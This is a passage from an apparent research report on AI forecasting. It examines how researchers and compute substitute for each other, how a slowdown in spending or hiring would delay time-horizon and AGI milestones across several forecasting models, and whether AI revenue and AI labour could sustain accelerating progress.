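| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently moved the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling on research effort, although with equal weights the ceiling would be about 300 times today's level. A tenfold increase in researchers would raise effort 2.9-fold at an elasticity of 0.89 and 3.2-fold at 1, so the difference hardly matters for an increase of that size.

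### Why the two estimates disagree

The same data on hiring and compute use can support either answer to whether researchers and compute can replace each other. Suppose that over several years researchers' pay doubles, the price of a FLOP falls by 90%, and the largest training run grows a thousandfold. A lab responds by employing five times as many researchers and using a thousand times as much research compute.

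Researchers have become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen 200-fold. Measured in raw compute, the elasticity of substitution σ is therefore ln 200 / ln 20, or about 1.8. But a near-frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much as before. Relative to experiments, researchers have become 50 times cheaper, while the number of experiments per researcher has fallen fivefold. Measured in experiments, σ is ln 5 / ln 50, or about 0.4.

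The data can't show which of these readings is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They had only a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year.

If the true ratio were different but constant, the constants in the regression would absorb the error. But a fixed ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so in the second version, which controls for training compute, compute per researcher can vary only through headcount. The estimate near zero therefore means only that headcounts didn't follow relative prices. It can't show how laboratories adjust the number of experiments, because the data contain no such adjustments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the fixed ratio could make this estimate badly wrong.

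They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the first estimate. The estimate changed a lot, which seems to count against raw compute, but the fixed ratio weakens this argument too. Any error in a company's training compute also appears in its research compute, which can make training compute look like an important control when it isn't.

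Pay data are better for some companies than for others. Financial statements cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For most other years, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from sources such as job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using.

The method assumes that laboratories chose their mix of people and compute in response to prices. They may instead have bought more compute because new methods needed it, or because investors gave them more money. Compute per researcher would then have risen while chips were getting cheaper, and the regression would overestimate how easily compute can replace researchers. With 27 observations and strong trends in almost every variable, these causes are hard to tell apart.

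### The case that compute is a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that evidence from other industries overstates how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited number of researchers, however brilliant, could make progress only five or six times as fast with today's compute. Other economic estimates imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

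He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. Better researchers could design more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop them as soon as the result was clear and optimise every part of the software. Washing-machine factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. He reached this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and says he could change his mind.

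The manufacturing estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold increase. They usually cover short periods, and over longer ones companies find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful, which moves the elasticity closer to 1. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers and don't account for differences in workers' ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

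Davidson also argues that a low elasticity would matter little at first. This holds for a tenfold increase in researchers, which raises effort 2.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 1. A thousandfold increase raises effort 10-fold and 32-fold respectively, so the lower elasticity would eliminate about two thirds of the potential gain.

He also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can rise even if compute doesn't. This helps only if experiments at a fixed level of capability stay useful as frontier models improve. If researchers need experiments near the frontier, the number they can run stays the same, because better algorithms make the frontier models more capable too.

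Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. If he is right that the number has fallen, Whitfill and Wu are also wrong to treat the ratio of research to training compute as fixed, at least for the field as a whole.

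His reply is weaker if much of the measured progress came from running known methods at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. In that case, measured efficiency could have kept rising even while a shortage of large experiments slowed the search for new methods. The number of researchers also grew over the decade, which could have hidden some of the slowdown.

### Results that appear only at large scale

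Small experiments can replace large ones only if they identify the right ideas. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which is good evidence that results can carry over to larger scales. However, predicting how a chosen method will perform is easier than finding which of many methods will perform best.

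In a made-up example, a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^19 FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in scale. It catches up at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and at 10^24 it needs only about a quarter of the old method's compute. A laboratory that tests only at 10^19 FLOP would reject the new method, but one that also tests at 10^17 and 10^18 could see the trend and keep it. That would be the right choice if the trend continues up to 10^24 FLOP.

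Trends seen in small models don't always continue at larger scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and reports that many changes look good at small scale but not at large. Other ideas are useless in small models. Training a model to reason, or to produce answers that people prefer, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, though both became very important for later models. Someone could have had these ideas much earlier but would have needed larger models to show their value.

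Compute may therefore limit some kinds of research more than others. Changes to prompts, or to the software around a model, need little compute to test. Ho suggests that better data and better tasks for reinforcement learning may also depend less on scale, though he isn't sure. New designs for pretraining probably depend on it most. If laboratories can move researchers to areas that need little compute, σ could be higher for research as a whole than for pretraining alone.

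If compute stopped growing, ideas could also run out faster. Eth and Davidson note that each increase in computing power has opened a new scale at which nobody had yet looked for better algorithms. With fixed compute, researchers would have to keep searching at scales where others had already found the easiest improvements. This would raise β and slow progress even if researchers could otherwise replace compute easily.

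### Experiments that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. A laboratory could give some research teams the usual amount of compute and others much less, then compare how much each team improved training efficiency. The difference in compute would have to be large. With equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the number of researchers raises effort 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58 and 1.33-fold if it is 0.5, a gap too small to detect in noisy results. Cutting compute by 90% would make it easier to tell these values apart, and is much cheaper than hiring ten times as many people.

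| σ | Research effort with a tenth of the compute | Researchers needed to offset half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 1.6× |
| 1 | 32% | 2× |
| 0.5 | 18% | no number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

The trial would also need to separate σ from the parallel-work penalty. If λ is 0.4, a fall in effort to 32% reduces progress only to 63%, which might look like easy substitution. A third group with a tenth of both the researchers and the compute would reveal λ, because its research effort should be a tenth of the normal level whatever σ is. A trial within one company would still miss any duplication of work between companies. It would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt to having less compute, or it would underestimate σ.

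Managers could answer the question in the last column of the table, which asks how many researchers a laboratory would need to maintain its pace if it lost half its research compute. If the two inputs have equal weight, an answer of "twice as many" points to an elasticity near 1, and "no number would be enough" points to one of 0.5 or less. Managers' answers would be informative because they regularly decide how to divide money between people and chips. But few have seen their laboratory operate with half its compute, and those who want a larger chip budget have a reason to call compute indispensable.

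Tests at larger scales would show how far small experiments can be trusted. Ho suggests repeating comparisons like Gundlach and colleagues' with more compute. A laboratory could also use its own records of ideas tested at several scales to count how often the idea that did best at small scale also did best in the largest run. Publishing yearly totals for research compute, separate from final training runs, would take even less work and would replace the weakest figure in Whitfill and Wu's data.

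## Forecasts when spending and hiring slow down

How much a spending freeze would slow AI depends mainly on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If spending then stops growing, and better chips let a dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation each year, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year.

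On a logarithmic scale, the old growth rate was ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48. If algorithmic progress continues unaffected, the new rate is ln 1.4 + ln 3, or 1.44, which is 58% of the old one. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the new rate is only 24% of the old one (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4). The last column of the table assumes that the time horizon previously doubled every seven months and rises as a fixed power of effective compute.

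| Case | Yearly growth of effective compute | Share of old rate | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 12× | 100% | 7 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 4.2× | 58% | 12 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.8× | 24% | 29 months |

A milestone that was one year away would take about 21 months in the milder case and just over four years in the more severe one.

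### From compute growth to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed a model in which algorithmic progress does slow in proportion to compute. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, C training compute and E experimental compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some unknown function F. The second is Jones's equation for research, with experimental compute as the only input.

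The first equation implies that

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when methods stay fixed. From the second equation, if experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

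growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

The last step relies on history. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With λ and β fixed, ε must then have been constant too, which makes the horizon a power of effective compute. If it stays constant, a forecaster doesn't need to know ε, λ or β separately:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

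Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ε is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8 if methods stayed fixed. This is somewhat less than the fourfold increase implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But OpenAI's total R&D compute and its models' horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the horizon grew almost tenfold for each tenfold increase in R&D compute. In the model, the difference comes from better algorithms, which result from the growth in experimental compute.

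Past data can't confirm that algorithms improved because of compute. Even if they had improved threefold a year for unrelated reasons, the horizon and compute would have followed equally straight lines on a logarithmic chart. The data therefore fit both the 58% and the 24% case, and choosing between them depends on the second equation.

Under that equation, one case leads to the other over time. When spending flattens, algorithmic progress at first continues at its old pace, then slows as ideas get harder to find and experimental compute grows too slowly to compensate. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because it takes only months when compute grows quickly. It takes much longer when compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, as the worked example's values show for two choices of λ.

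| Time since spending stopped growing | Progress relative to old rate, λ = 1 | With λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 58% | 58% |
| 1 year | 37% | 45% |
| 2 years | 31% | 39% |
| 5 years | 26% | 31% |
| Eventually | 24% | 24% |

A forecast that leaves out the transition overstates how much a hard freeze harms AI progress in the first few years. The error is smaller if spending slows gradually.

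### The test on two model families

If the model is right, AI models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, and the slope should be the same for every set of methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ mainly in compute. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

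Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. They therefore used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and replaced its actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved that loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

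Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the fit decisive. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and a slight bend remained after the adjustment. It also tests only the link between effective compute and the horizon. Because methods are the same within each family, the fit can't show whether researchers would find fewer new methods with less experimental compute.

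### Delays of two to seven years

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation to convert dollars into FLOP. They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

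| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Suppose progress runs at full speed until the start of 2028 and at a third of that speed afterwards. A milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives two years late, and one due a year later arrives four years late. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online essay, calculates that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays a one-month horizon by around a year at the long-run pace. In a slowdown, the same progress takes several years.

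Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve in which ε falls as compute grows. It fits the two model families slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. If ε instead rises with compute, the delays in the table are too long.

### Adding researchers

The basic model leaves out researchers, so a hiring freeze has no effect in it. An appendix replaces experimental compute, E, with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers. Growth in research effort is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs. The original result still holds if staff and compute slow down together, which Whitfill and colleagues find plausible because both depend on the same investment.

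They also estimate that halving the growth of compute alone would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, given a weight of 0.67 on staff, returns to research of 0.95 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. The table uses the same values to show what happens when compute spending, hiring or both stop growing. It again assumes that compute grows fourfold a year at first, and 1.4-fold after spending flattens.

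| What stops growing | Eventual progress relative to old rate |
|---|---|
| Hiring | 86% |
| Spending on compute | 35% |
| Both | 21% |

Stopping the growth of compute spending slows progress far more than stopping hiring, even though staff have twice the weight of compute in research. This is because compute had been growing much faster than staff, and it also raises capability directly through training. If staff have a weight of only a third, which is closer to their share of development costs, a hiring freeze slows progress to about 94% of its old rate.

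These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. If researchers and compute replace each other less easily, continued hiring makes up for less of the lost compute than the 35% figure implies. A hiring freeze could also slow progress more than the table shows if researchers became the scarce input.

### Faster doublings since 2024

Evidence soon cast doubt on the assumption that the horizon grows at a constant rate. METR's original report had already noted a possible acceleration in 2024, based on only six models. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, used an expanded set of tasks and found much faster recent growth.

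| Period or reading | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

METR later corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Forecasters who allow for noise tend to put the recent doubling time at around four months. Progress has also accelerated outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

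In the proportional model, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to grow 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 11-fold a year. OpenAI's capacity, measured in gigawatts of power, grew only about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. More efficient chips make compute grow faster than power capacity, but not nearly 11-fold a year, so total compute can't explain the change.

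Reinforcement learning might explain the faster doublings, because for a while developers could scale it up much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, therefore expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If so, the speedup was temporary and the underlying trend still follows compute.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR found that progress at the company had accelerated 1.9-fold, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research work. If that estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its old pace.

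This result counts against simple proportionality, but it doesn't refute the model within its stated limits. Whitfill and colleagues excluded a software-only singularity, in which AI labour speeds up algorithmic progress without more compute, and they expected their forecasts to fail if one began. METR's statement also concerns training compute, while the model uses total R&D compute, so faster growth in experimental compute could have contributed to the acceleration. The measurement is uncertain too. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

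A faster starting pace changes the slowdown forecast even if horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth. If compute growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 28, while one that doubled every four months would double every 16.

### Higher spending plans

OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. If higher spending postpones the slowdown by a year, milestones can arrive more than a year sooner. In the example where progress runs at a third of its old speed from 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2030 arrives in 2034. If the slowdown starts in 2029 instead, the milestone arrives in 2032. The gain is smaller if OpenAI is only buying chips earlier than it otherwise would have.

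A developer can also postpone the effect by giving training a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if laboratories' total compute grew more slowly. The proportional model assumes constant shares. If training's share of R&D compute rises from 10% to 20%, training compute doubles and experimental compute falls by 11%. With returns to research of 0.95, effective compute ends up about 1.8 times as high. In the worked example, that gain equals less than three months of progress while spending grows, but nearly a year once spending is flat and algorithmic progress has slowed too. A laboratory can repeat the move only a few times before it runs out of experimental compute.

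### Davidson's compute requirement

Other forecasters start from the amount of effective compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do almost everything people can. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, also called the Full Takeoff Model, bases this amount on estimates of the compute needed to train something like a human brain. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses labour, capital and effective compute as inputs, and AI gradually automates more tasks as effective compute grows.

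If spending levels off in such a model, effective compute grows only through better chips and better software. Research on both slows if hiring levels off too, unless AI can do more of the work. The size of either effect depends on how easily the inputs can replace each other, but the predicted date of AGI depends even more on how much compute AGI requires.

Davidson's original settings put full economic automation in 2040. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later forum post, raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, in line with newer data from Epoch AI. It also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP, on the view that existing AI could already automate 1–10% of AI research tasks. These changes moved the date to around 2030, with a range from 2026 in the aggressive scenario to 2035 in the conservative one.

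The updated growth rate is the same as in the worked example, so the example shows how long a laboratory would need to cover those four disputed orders of magnitude.

| Growth of effective compute | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 12× a year | 3.7 years |
| 4.2× a year (flat spending, algorithms unaffected) | 6.4 years |
| 2.5× a year (original settings) | 10 years |
| 1.8× a year (flat spending, algorithms slow too) | 15 years |

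While inputs grow quickly, an error of four orders of magnitude in the estimated requirement for AGI shifts its forecast date by less than four years, but after a severe slowdown the same error shifts it by 15 years. Slower growth therefore delays AGI and makes its date much harder to predict.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each contributing about half an order of magnitude a year. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting models reason at length or use tools. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible if these trends continued.

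Aschenbrenner's two main trends, growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency, add up to 1 order of magnitude a year. With flat spending and chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the total would fall to 0.65 if algorithmic progress kept its pace, and to 0.29 if it slowed in proportion to compute. He doesn't derive algorithmic progress from the number of researchers or experiments, so his method can't be used to estimate the effect of a hiring freeze. He expected the rapid increase in spending to end around the early 2030s, and argued that AGI would become less likely in any given year after that.

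His forecast relies most on the assumption that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce something like an automated researcher. Slower spending would delay that jump, but evidence about spending can't show whether the jump would be large enough.

### Investment as an outcome in GATE

Davidson and Aschenbrenner largely treat the growth of spending as given. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, investment depends on what AI is expected to earn. The model simulates how the economy divides its output between consumption and investment, and its compute between training and inference. More capable AI automates more work, which raises output and pays for more compute. Research improves hardware and software, but steady gains require ever more research.

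Spending can therefore level off in *GATE* only if something in the model causes it to, such as a higher cost of expanding quickly. The model includes these adjustment costs for both computing and other capital, but they represent construction delays only indirectly. In its later work on lead times, Epoch AI cites this limitation as a reason to moderate *GATE*'s predictions.

*GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its most important assumption is that enough effective compute will eventually automate all work, which makes enormous investments worthwhile before AI has earned much. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* lists as a limitation the related assumption that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour in every task. If AI could not do some valuable work, returns would be lower, and investors would have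 reason to stop increasing their spending earlier. *GATE* also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

### Todd's deadline around 2030

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd argues that better AI requires exponential growth in both investment and the research workforce, and that both will start to reach bottlenecks around 2030 if they keep growing at current rates. Simplifying somewhat, he concludes that probably either AGI will arrive by about then or progress will slow significantly. In a forum version, *The case for AGI by 2030*, he adds that hybrid outcomes are possible.

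In the worked example, nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and each tenfold increase has the same chance of being enough. If spending flattens, the expected number of tenfold increases per year falls to 58% of its old value at first, and to 24% if algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The chance of reaching AGI in a given year falls by roughly as much, but not to zero. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2030, it could still arrive later in the 2030s, though progress would be slower than the old trend suggested.

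Todd's argument also depends on both inputs reaching their limits at about the same time. Under the labour extension above, a shortage of researchers alone would slow progress only modestly, unless researchers are hard to replace with compute. His deadline therefore depends mostly on money. He allows that new sources of progress, which have appeared every couple of years, could maintain or increase the pace.

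### The shape of the curve in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses its December 2025 model to predict when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI that can replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. The forecasters choose a horizon that would correspond to this ability and convert METR's horizon trend from a trend over time into a trend over effective compute. They then calculate when effective compute will reach the required level, given projected compute, human researchers and help from AI.

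Unlike a simple extrapolation, this model projects that growth in compute and staff will slow. Adjusting these projections made the median date for a related milestone about a year later. Including experimental compute as an input to research, which the group's older model had left out, added about another year. These two changes account for two of the five years between the old median and the new one. Another two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, and the last year came from other updated parameters.

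The shape of the horizon trend affects the forecast more than the slowdown in inputs does. The group expects superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. It reasons that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, replacing this curve with an exponential one moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With the recent four-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030.

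In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, superexponential growth means that ε rises with compute, the opposite of the bend they found in the two model families. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes seven months and each later one needs 10% less growth in effective compute than the one before. If effective compute grows at a steady pace, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. If spending is flat from the start, this takes 10 years in the milder case of the worked example and 24 years in the more severe one. Flat spending therefore delays an infinite horizon without preventing it, whereas exponential growth never produces one.

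Slower growth in inputs also pushes the later part of the forecast further out. AI Futures Project members told a reader that they expect growth in compute and staff to slow over time, so a small increase in the required compute can mean a delay of many years. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

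### The 2026 updates

New data moved the AI Futures Project's forecast dates much more than the input projections did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to Time Horizon 1.1.

The next update added two other ways to estimate the required compute, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project took as a mildly encouraging sign. The agreement is weaker evidence about a spending slowdown, because all three methods use the same projections of compute and staff. The group hadn't updated those projections since December, and co-author Brendan Halstead had since come to expect more investment than the group had assumed.

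The simplest version of the coding method doesn't include compute or staff. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up from AI and extrapolates the growth of the result. With Kokotajlo's estimates, a twofold speed-up becomes the 20-fold speed-up of an Automated Coder after 4.2 doublings of five months each, or about 21 months. This extrapolation would give the same date if spending or hiring flattened, but the full model's forecast would change, because slower growth in inputs reduces the growth of effective compute.

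According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the forecasters in the November 2026 update consider it likely that an AI able to take over AI research completely will arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030. METR's study of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change, so the forecast depends heavily on the study's uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Zvi puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

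If the group is right, a decline in spending growth from 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone. If research automation takes even two or three years longer, the slowdown matters again, and so does whether ε rises or falls. The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they don't cover pauses like those of 2026. The group's model can simulate cuts in training compute, so it can be used to estimate the effect of such a pause separately.

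## AI revenue and AI labour as new inputs

A slowdown in spending or hiring would matter less if better AI models brought in more money and did more of the research themselves. In one feedback loop, better models earn revenue and attract investors, which pays for the compute to improve the next models. In the other, better models can take over work from researchers, which speeds up the search for algorithms that improve the next models.

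80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the money loop with a chip that costs $2 an hour to run. If the chip could do a knowledge worker's job, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and investors would have reason to put trillions of dollars into chip production. But new chips need factories and data centres, which take years to build. The research loop could be much faster because it can run on chips that a laboratory already has.

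### Revenue and compute spending

Anthropic provides the best revenue data because it published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned share sale. The table takes first-half figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, third-quarter revenue from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and third-quarter costs from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. All the figures come from company statements.

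| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | $1.70 |

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold and its compute bill grew 3.8-fold. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. That is still equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, but the third quarter's compute bill was larger than the bill for the whole first half.

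Half of that bill went on short-term capacity, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. When a company needs chips quickly, its revenue can therefore grow faster than the compute it buys. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

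Investors still matter for longer-term commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it has since reported commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the commitments run until 2045.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Its chief financial officer said annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion, but OpenAI has not confirmed that figure. If the report is right, revenue has grown about 3.5-fold since the end of 2025, slightly more than the planned threefold rise in OpenAI's compute spending for 2026.

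A laboratory can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which doesn't bring more money to the field. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, therefore looked at the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini. This combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The acceleration came largely from Anthropic's rising share of the total, so it may not last if Anthropic's growth keeps slowing.

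### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the research loop would be strong enough to keep speeding up AI progress even if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

returns to research × e₁ × e₂ > 1

Here e₁ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and e₂ is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms).

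Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 and e₂ at 6.5, which puts the threshold for e₁ at 1/6.5, or about 15%. With these values, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%, which eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency. If e₁ is above the threshold, each round of efficiency gains is larger than the last.

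Their rough estimate for e₁ is only 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. An initial 1% gain then leads to further gains of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. AI labour can therefore greatly increase the effect of extra researchers or chips without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. Likewise, evidence that the speed of progress has doubled doesn't show that the product is above 1.

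### What the numbers rest on

Cunningham and colleagues get returns to research effort of 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the first rate on Ho's 2024 study and the second on staff and experimental compute, which have each grown at about that rate. They leave out inference compute used for research because no laboratory publishes what share of its spending goes to it.

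The value of e₂ comes from the slope of a line relating ECI scores to the logarithm of training compute. On that line, ten times the compute adds 15 points. The earlier estimate, based on compute's share of recent progress, was about ten points, with a range from 2 to 19. Models with more compute also tend to use newer methods, which could make the slope too steep. Treating an efficiency gain as equivalent to more compute adds uncertainty if the gain depends on scale.

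The 9% figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside the coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, so the calculation starts at 1. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity, in a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Growth from 1 to 4 over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

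Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research effort should rise by less than staff productivity, because labour is only one of its inputs. If labour has a weight of one third, about its share of development costs, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. Other changes to the inputs can raise or lower research effort.

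| Assumption changed | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Ten times the compute adds 10 ECI points | 0.4 |
| Staff have a weight of one third | 0.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |

Tenfold growth is Ho's current best guess, so one plausible change can reverse the result. But if research effort has also grown faster than threefold a year, the last figure is too high. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for ruling out an acceleration.

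The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Equal steps on the index need not be equally useful to researchers, since a weak model can suggest a line of code but a stronger one can run an experiment.

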